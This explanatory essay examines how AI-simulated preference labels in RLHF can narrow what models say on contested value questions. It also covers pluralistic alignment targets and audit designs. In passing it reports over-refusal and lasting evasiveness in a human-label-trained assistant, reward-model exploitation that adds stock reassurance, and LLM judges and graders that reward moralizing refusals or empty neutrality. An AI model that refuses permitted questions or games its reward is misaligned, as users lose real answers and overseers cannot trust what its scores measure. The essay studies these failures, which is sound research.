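The reference model no longer affects training, so the pressure to write readable text is gone. The researchers tested the method on two models and measured the perplexity of their output, which is usually low for natural text. Perplexity for the smaller model, OPT-1.3B, was about 7 with the standard method and 2,344 with the new one. Llama-2-7B answered one question by repeating the word "thank" over and over.

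One method applies an entropy bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and keeps a KL penalty for the rest. With this method, the gap between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, where 0 is a perfect match. The Llama model's answers also became more than twice as long on average (254 against 108). Their measured entropy was lower than under the standard method (0.79 against 1.05), so the closer match to the reward model evidently did not come with more varied text.

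Slocum's team keep the reference model but give variety its own weight, α:

π(y) = ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(reward(y) / α) / Z

This is the standard method when α equals β. With α at 1, β at 0.1 and accurate labels, the optimized model gives A 60% of the time on the contested pair if the reference model is evenly split, and still 55% of the time if the reference model favours B nine to one.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B on a public dataset of human preferences and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. Across all nine pairings of three diversity measures with three quality measures, their method gave a better trade-off than raising the ordinary sampling temperature, which changes each token separately and quickly produces nonsense. But quality also fell as α rose, and the best results came from values of α between β and 1, which still overweight majorities.

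Slocum and colleagues suggest that noisy labels may explain this. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset, and much of that disagreement is thought to be random. Exaggerating the majority's lead then removes mistakes, as a majority vote would. A developer wants this for the temperature question, where the two dissenting votes are probably slips, but on the question about parents it removes 40 people's views. Xiao's team similarly want preferences to match only on prompts without a single correct answer, so someone has to identify those prompts.

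Both methods also use the reward model's preferences as their target. If the simulator supplied the labels, a policy that matches those preferences perfectly gives A 98% of the time on the contested pair.

### Four ways the loss could look to a user

So far the policy could only choose between A and B. A real policy can also give a noncommittal answer or refuse. Suppose the reference model argues for the duty to parents 45% of the time, argues against it 45% of the time, hedges 9% of the time and refuses 1% of the time. If all answers of the same kind score alike, a rare kind catches up with A when its margin over A reaches

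β × ln(how many times more often the reference model gives A)

With β at 0.1, a hedge needs a margin of 0.16 over A, which corresponds to the simulator preferring the hedge 54% of the time. A refusal needs a margin of 0.38, which corresponds to 59%. A slight but consistent preference can therefore determine what nearly every user sees.

If the simulator prefers A to hedges and refusals, and not only to B, the policy will argue for one side as if the question were settled. This seems most likely when the simulator's instructions ask for a direct answer. Users would get a confident case for looking after one's parents, with the objections missing or dismissed.

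If the simulator scores neutral answers above committed ones, almost everyone gets the same stock hedge. When hedges score 0.5 higher than A, their share of answers rises from 9% to about 97%. An auditor who counted answers for and against the duty would find no lean toward either side, although neither the 60 people nor the 40 got the answer they preferred.

Refusals score highest only if the simulator treats engaging with the question as the main risk. The judge in Zhang's study mostly preferred answers that complied, so a simulator like that judge would push the policy away from refusing.

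Optimization produces moralizing boilerplate only if the simulator scores answers higher for a phrase or tone regardless of the question. If a reassuring sentence adds 0.3 to an answer's score, the answer wins only 57% of comparisons against the same answer without it. But at a β of 0.1, training makes the version with the sentence 20 times more likely relative to the version without it. The sentence can then appear in answers to many kinds of prompts, including answers that already argue one side or hedge.

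### Refusals and boilerplate in Constitutional AI

One-sided arguments and stock hedges are predictions from the formula, but Bai and colleagues observed refusals and boilerplate. Their earlier assistant, trained on human labels, often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. Bai's team traced this to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts when asked to pick the more harmless response. Training on human labels can therefore produce a policy that refuses too much, even without a simulator.

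The policies trained on the simulator's labels were almost never evasive. But when over-trained, they could be too harsh, or could add stock reassurance to their responses to most of the prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one correctly said no, condemned racism and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues describe this as a policy exploiting its reward model, but don't report how often it happened.

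Besides clamping the labels, the team rewrote some of the simulator's principles to discourage accusatory or overreacting responses. This seemed to help, though they judged it by reading samples. Both changes affect tone without giving the reward model information about how many people hold a different view.

In the same experiment, crowdworkers made 8,135 harmlessness comparisons among policies trained on simulated or human labels, and rated those trained on simulated labels as more harmless. Harmlessness scores even fell late in training for the policy trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai's team suspect that this policy was becoming more evasive, which crowdworkers had new instructions to mark down.

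This is not a clean test of the labels, because the policies started from different models and the human labels dated from a period when the instructions favoured evasive answers. The simulator supplied only the harmlessness labels, while people supplied those for helpfulness. A question about racial superiority is also a poor substitute for a divisive prompt, since the developers wanted one clear answer to it.

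### Opinions before and after training

There is less direct evidence about the spread of opinions. Xiao's team cite a finding by Santurkar and colleagues that language models often give more than 99% probability to the dominant opinion on a question. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites Wang and colleagues' finding that models trained with RLHF and the usual KL penalty can express only a limited range of political views. Both findings fit the formula, but some of the narrowness seen after training could have existed before it.

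Slocum and colleagues compared a model's answers to factual multiple-choice questions before and after preference training with DPO. The probabilities the model assigned to its answers were less well calibrated after training. This shows that preference training can add unwarranted certainty, but factual questions are closer to the agreed pair than to the contested one.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, found much less change on questions about values. They compared the original versions of five models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with the versions released after alignment training. Each model had to write 5, 10 or 20 different arguments for each of 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas and 63 questions on public issues. GPT-4o then labelled the values behind each argument, such as privacy or honesty.

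Nair and Wang measured the diversity of a model's arguments by grouping those that appealed to the same value and compressing each group with gzip. Repetitive text compresses more, so a lower compression ratio means greater diversity. On the public issues, diversity was about the same or slightly lower after alignment for most values. It also changed little on the dilemmas, rising slightly for Mistral-7B. They conclude that alignment can preserve nuanced perspectives on a value.

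I read this as useful evidence of what aligned models can write when asked, but it doesn't tell us what they say unprompted. The instructions required ten different arguments, so even a model that would normally defend only the duty to parents had to produce that many. Compression also measures repeated wording, not which side an argument supports. Mistral-7B is a weak test because it was aligned only by instruction tuning, without training on preferences.

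Another result in the same study suggests that alignment narrows the models' answers. Nair and Wang told the models to put the arguments they agreed with first, and sampled ten responses to each prompt. After alignment, the models could still produce a wide range of arguments, but the order of the values was generally more consistent from one sample to the next. A user who asks for a short answer may see only the arguments that come first.

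The values a model favoured when it had to choose between two actions correlated only weakly with those it put first in its longer responses. A forced choice between A and B is therefore a poor guide to what the same model would write about ageing parents.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have trained a reward model on simulated labels, used it to train a policy, and compared that policy on divisive prompts with one trained on human labels. Researchers have separately measured several steps in this process, including the simulator's verdicts, the reward model's margins, and the loss of variety during policy training. The formula for the best policy is a mathematical result. We can infer from these findings that a simulator's false consensus narrows what a deployed policy tells people about contested values, but nobody knows how large the effect is.

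A clean experiment would train both policies from the same model on the same prompts and answer pairs, changing only the source of the labels. It would also need to vary β, because a single small value could hide the effect. At a β of 0.1, the best policy under accurate human labels gives B about 17 times in 1,000, and the best policy under the simulator's labels practically never does. A researcher who sampled 100 answers from each would have an 18% chance of seeing no B from either, and might conclude that the simulator's labels had done no harm. At a β of 1, 100 answers from each would include about 40 B answers under the human labels and 2 under the simulator's.

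## Choosing and testing how the model should answer when people disagree

That experiment could show how much simulated labels narrow a policy's answers, but not how the policy should answer a question about the duty to parents. The developer has to choose a target first. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three: covering the main views in one answer, adapting to the user, and varying answers in proportion to a population's views. A policy could also ask for clarification or take the majority's side.

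### Five targets and the rewards they need

Sorensen's team call an answer Overton-pluralistic if it covers all the reasonable answers to a question. (The Overton window is the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time.) On the duty to parents, such an answer would explain why many people believe in it and others don't, and users could weigh the arguments themselves. But someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and including too many creates false balance. People who wanted advice may also be annoyed to get a summary of opinions.

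The reward for this target has to score how well the whole answer represents each view. One way is to have people on each side rate how fairly the answer states their position. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, Anthropic has worked since early 2024 towards a similar standard, under which people who hold a political view would agree with Claude's description of it.

The developer then has to combine the ratings. As with pessimistic scores, A may have the highest average rating while the balanced answer has the highest minimum. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules ranging from the average to the minimum, so choosing one means deciding how much the minority counts.

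A policy is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of that population supports the duty, the policy would argue for it in 60 conversations out of 100 and against it in 40. This is the right target for simulating a survey, and across many users it ensures that the minority's view still appears. But each user gets an answer at random. If users also divide 60/40, only 52% get the answer they prefer (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% if the policy always gives the majority's answer. Sorensen's team also point out that harmful opinions would appear often if they were common, and that a general chatbot has no obvious target population.

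Training on a fixed reward for each answer produces this mix only if β suits the scale of the scores. Comparing the policy's whole distribution with the human shares is more direct. The developer can do this with the reward model's loss for soft labels, replacing the predicted probability with the policy's share of A answers.

The policy can adapt its answer to the user, which Sorensen and colleagues call steerable pluralism. The answer has to follow faithfully from a stated perspective, such as a religion or a school of philosophy. Someone who asks what their faith teaches about ageing parents then gets a useful reply instead of a survey of other people's opinions. But the policy might flatter users or guess their views from stereotypes. Its reward model must receive the perspective as part of the input, and people who hold that perspective should supply the labels.

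A large change in the answers doesn't show that the policy adapted correctly. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) recommend checking whether the change brings the policy closer to the group's actual preferences. Suppose 65% of retired people prefer A. A policy that argues for A 60% of the time by default, and 95% of the time when it knows the user is retired, has gone from 5 points below the true share to 30 points above it.

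Asking for clarification suits prompts that people read in different ways. Someone who asks about ageing parents may want material for an essay or help with a decision about their own mother, and the model can find out which with one question. Clarification can't settle a disagreement over values, and a policy that only asks questions is evasive. The reward has to cover the whole conversation, because a clarifying question is useful only if it improves the answer that follows.

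The last option, always giving the majority's answer, is predictable and gives 60 of 100 people the answer they prefer. It also works for systems that have to choose a single action. But the other 40 never see their view, and the same people may be outvoted on many questions. An ordinary reward model with a small β produces this behavior as long as it ranks the majority's answer first, which a simulator may fail to do.

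### Why a correct 60/40 margin doesn't reward balance

Suppose the developer wants balanced answers and has a reward model with the correct margin of 0.41 between A and B. That margin sets only the difference in score between two one-sided answers. If no rater compared a balanced answer with A or B, the balanced answer's score depends on how the reward model generalizes from other prompts.

We can't tell from the votes on A and B how those comparisons would have turned out. In the first invented population below, everyone likes their own side's answer best and the balanced one second. In the second, half of each side likes the balanced answer best.

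| | Own side's answer comes first for everyone | Balanced answer comes first for half of each side |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 60% | 60% |
| Prefer the balanced answer to A | 40% | 70% |
| Prefer the balanced answer to B | 60% | 80% |
| Share of balanced answers after optimization | 6% | over 99.9% |

The bottom row assumes a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all three comparisons, a β of 0.1, and a reference model that gives each answer equally often. The policy could give a balanced answer almost never or almost always, even with identical votes on A and B.

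Shrinking the margin between A and B to zero wouldn't help either, because the policy would then alternate between two one-sided answers. The developer has to add balanced answers to the training data and collect votes on them. Even that isn't enough in the first population, where people really do prefer A to the balanced answer. A developer who still wants balance there has to reward it directly, for example with ratings of how fairly an answer states each view.

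### When people disagree about facts

Suppose 40 of 100 people say that antibiotics cure colds. Those 40 people are wrong, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. A policy that gave each answer as often as people chose it would give bad medical advice 40% of the time, and a balanced answer would present an error as a respectable opinion. The contested pair also has a 60/40 vote, so the developer can't tell the two cases apart by looking at votes.

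Sorensen's definitions only partly solve this. An answer counts as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. It counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Taken literally, the second definition makes a popular error reasonable. Sorensen does allow extra top-down restrictions, for safety for instance, and suggests stating how much support each view has. A developer should probably go further and check the evidence before considering how many people agree.

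In *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction. When a model's stored knowledge conflicts with a retrieved document, or a user bases a request on a false premise, they want the model to check trustworthy outside sources. But they argue that many dilemmas about ethics and values have no established truth to look up. They consider it an open question whether a model should then refuse, ask for clarification or state its own position.

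Many prompts involve disagreement about both facts and values. People may differ over the duty to parents partly because they disagree about whether care at home keeps old people healthier, which researchers can study. A developer can break such a prompt into separate claims and have experts check the factual ones. The developer can also show a new group of raters a summary of the evidence before they vote. If the vote on antibiotics goes from 60/40 to 95/5, the split was mostly about facts. If the vote on parents barely moves, the split is more likely about values, though this isn't proof, since people sometimes reject good evidence because they dislike what it implies.

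Experts should judge the factual claims, and a sample of the population can show how people divide over the rest. Neither group's answers determine which target to use. Wu and Bodhwani stress that learning what people believe is separate from deciding how a system should act on it. In practice the developer makes that decision, and should state it publicly for each type of prompt. Governments can also influence it as customers. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) mentions a July 2025 US executive order that aims to keep "woke" AI systems out of government use, and adds that it was unclear how companies could comply.

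### A test with known human splits

Once the developer has written down a target, an auditor can test the policy against it:

1. Collect prompts for which the human split is known, from surveys or from an audit. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names OpinionQA and its international counterpart GlobalOpinionQA as two widely used sources.
2. Record the target for each prompt before looking at any answers.
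3. Sample about 100 full answers to each prompt, each in a new conversation and with the settings that users will get.
4. Code the stance of every answer. A prompt published with *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) has a language model label each answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The auditor should split "other" into refusals, clarifying questions and irrelevant replies, and have people check a sample of the labels.
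5. Compare the counts with the target.

The third step requires full answers because users see those. Wu and Bodhwani warn against replacing them with the probabilities of option letters or the percentages a model reports when asked.

For proportional answers, the simplest comparison is the difference between the policy's share and the human share. If the shares from 100 votes and 100 sampled answers each have a standard error of about 5 points, the standard error of their difference is about 7, so a gap under 14 points could easily be chance. A policy that argues for the duty 98 times in 100 would be 38 points above a human share of 60%.

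A "both" label isn't enough for balanced answers. Wu and Bodhwani measure coverage (the fraction of people's views that the answer includes) and validity (the fraction of the answer's views that people hold). If people hold four distinct views on the duty to parents, an answer that lists those four and eight others has full coverage but a validity of one third.

Some failures produce the same counts as success, so each target needs an additional check.

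| Target | Expected result on the duty to parents | Failure that could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the main views | 100 "both" | Stock hedging without the actual arguments |
| Match the population | 60 "yes", 40 "no" | The same mix on every question, whatever the human split |
| Adapt to the user | Follows the perspective the user states | Agreeing with users' factual mistakes as well |
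| Ask for clarification | 100 clarifying questions | No useful answer once the user replies |
| Follow the majority | 100 "yes" | A one-sided simulator that happened to pick the majority's view |

Prompts that people agree on expose most of these failures. Whichever target the developer chose for divisive prompts, every policy should give 68 degrees Fahrenheit as the equivalent of 20 degrees Celsius. Even the proportional policy should give that answer every time, rather than sometimes answering 52 to match the two people who got it wrong. A policy that hedges on everything fails this test, even though it passes on the prompt about duty to parents.

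Arithmetic questions aren't enough as a control, because a policy could learn to hedge on anything that sounds like ethics and still answer them directly. The auditor should add moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether it's wrong to hurt a pet for fun, and factual questions with a popular wrong answer. For policies that adapt to the user, Wu and Bodhwani recommend questions on which groups barely differ. If the policy's answers to these questions change with the user's group, it is inventing differences. For the majority target, the auditor needs prompts on which the simulator and the human majority favour different answers.

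Averages can hide errors too. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, one group chooses an option 80% of the time and another group of the same size chooses it 20% of the time. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall average of 50% right, but it is off by 60 points for each group.

### How an LLM evaluator brings false consensus back

Developers often compare policies by having a language model judge their answers. Suppose one policy always gives A on the contested pair and another gives A 60% of the time, and the judge, like the simulator, prefers A to B 98% of the time. When both give A, each wins half the comparisons. The one-sided policy therefore wins

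0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.98 = 69%

A developer who keeps the policy with the higher win rate would discard the one that matched the population exactly. With people as judges, the one-sided policy would still win 54% of the time. Win rates favour the majority target whether people or a simulator judge, but a simulator makes the advantage much larger.

Zhang and colleagues found that, where raters disagreed, their judge favoured compliance over refusal and strongly favoured some kinds of refusal over others. Refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of comparisons with refusals that didn't, and lost 12%. Judgmental refusals won 65% and lost 25%. Refusals that clearly stated the model couldn't comply won only 22%. A developer who uses such a judge to choose between policies could end up with the moralizing tone that Bai's team tried to remove.

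For ambiguous prompts, Zhang's team used CocoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply fulfil. Answers that covered several readings scored 8.48 out of 10 on average, and clarifying questions scored 6.94. Clarifying questions also did worse on the divisive prompts they found in WildBench. A model asked for clarification in six of the ambiguous cases and lost in five. No one reports how people would have scored these answers, so users might also prefer several readings at once. But a developer who had chosen clarification as the target would see the score drop by about a point and a half and could conclude that the policy had got worse.

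Zhang and colleagues propose restricting general benchmarks to prompts on which people agree. Their five-score classifier would flag the divisive prompts, and the benchmark's creators could then examine and remove them. This would avoid unfairly penalizing a model that has a consistent policy of refusing or asking for clarification.

Removing these prompts also hides the behaviour that an auditor of false consensus most needs to see. On the remaining prompts, a policy that argues for one side of every contested question could score as well as one that matches its target. The classifier is also unreliable. Of the 50 WildBench prompts it rated most divisive, at least 21 involved neither a dispute over whether to refuse nor an ambiguous request, though people may have disagreed about them for other reasons. Moving flagged prompts to a separate benchmark and testing stances there would be better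 than deleting them.

### Training models to match survey answers

Standard alignment seems to move models away from the distribution of human opinion. Sorensen and colleagues compared models from three families before and after alignment, using survey questions that people in the US, Japan and Germany had answered. The aligned versions were further from people's answers in every case. For Gemma 7B, the distance from US answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match.

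In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the share of Americans who chose each option in OpinionQA, using the same kind of loss as for soft labels. Jo measured how far the model's shares were from the human ones, counting an error between neighbouring options as smaller than one between opposite extremes.

| Method | Average distance from people's answers |
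|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Trained on human shares, new questions | 0.13 |
| Best temperature for each question, chosen with the human answers | 0.11 |

Training did nearly as well on unseen questions as a method that had access to the answers. Training on one topic also improved the match on another in almost every combination. Some of the largest gains were in answers about trust in institutions after training on politics or COVID-19.

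The other results are less encouraging for a chatbot. Jo sampled 100 written answers to each of eight open questions, including ones about the model's views on the death penalty and universal healthcare, and found no discernible difference after training. The model had learned to spread its probability over the letters A to D, but apparently wrote the same things as before. A developer who tested only multiple-choice answers would have missed this.

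Training also made the model less certain and less accurate on questions with one right answer. This happened in almost all of the 15 subjects shown from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo suspects that the uncertainty the model learned about option letters carried over to these questions. When he instead trained the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, its MMLU results improved, but it often told only the first half of a joke. These results come from one very small model, and larger ones may do better.

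"Distributional alignment" can refer to writing style as well as opinions. In *PolyAlign*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) train models to match how people write in different settings, grouped by language, type of conversation and length of reply. A model could match people's style perfectly in every group and still defend only one view on the duty to parents.

There is less work on balanced answers. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that pursue one of Sorensen's three targets and check it against a defined group of people. They fall into 18 entries on matching shares, 16 on adapting to a perspective, and 4 on covering the main views, with a paper counted more than once if it covers several combinations of target and group. One of those four is *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026). None of the four tests whether a country or a subgroup would find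 its own views in the answers.

### The laboratories' own tests of even-handedness

Anthropic has reported on political bias in each of its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, and automated the test that November. The test gives a model paired requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, such as one to argue that the US Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and another to argue that the Act weakens it. The aim, quoted in Fortune (2025), is for the model to treat competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the test also measures how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

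Claude models grade the answers, so Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade the answers to a subsample of 250 prompts. According to the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. An automated grader can reward the empty neutrality that agreed prompts are meant to catch.

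Like the prompts in Nair and Wang's study, paired requests show what arguments a model can produce when told to, but not how it answers by default.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that comes closer to ordinary use, with realistic prompts for ChatGPT without web search. The Decoder reports that it has around 500 prompts on 100 political and cultural topics, worded from liberal to neutral to conservative. In October 2025, OpenAI reported 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. GPT-5 stayed close to objective on neutral prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal prompts caused more bias than conservative ones.

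Neither company's test, as published, compares a model's answers with the share of people who hold each view. OpenAI's test also assumes a particular way the model should answer, because it counts personal opinions and one-sided framing as bias. A policy that argued for the duty to parents in 60 of 100 answers and against it in the other 40 would exactly match the population's 60–40 split, but the test would count every answer as one-sided.
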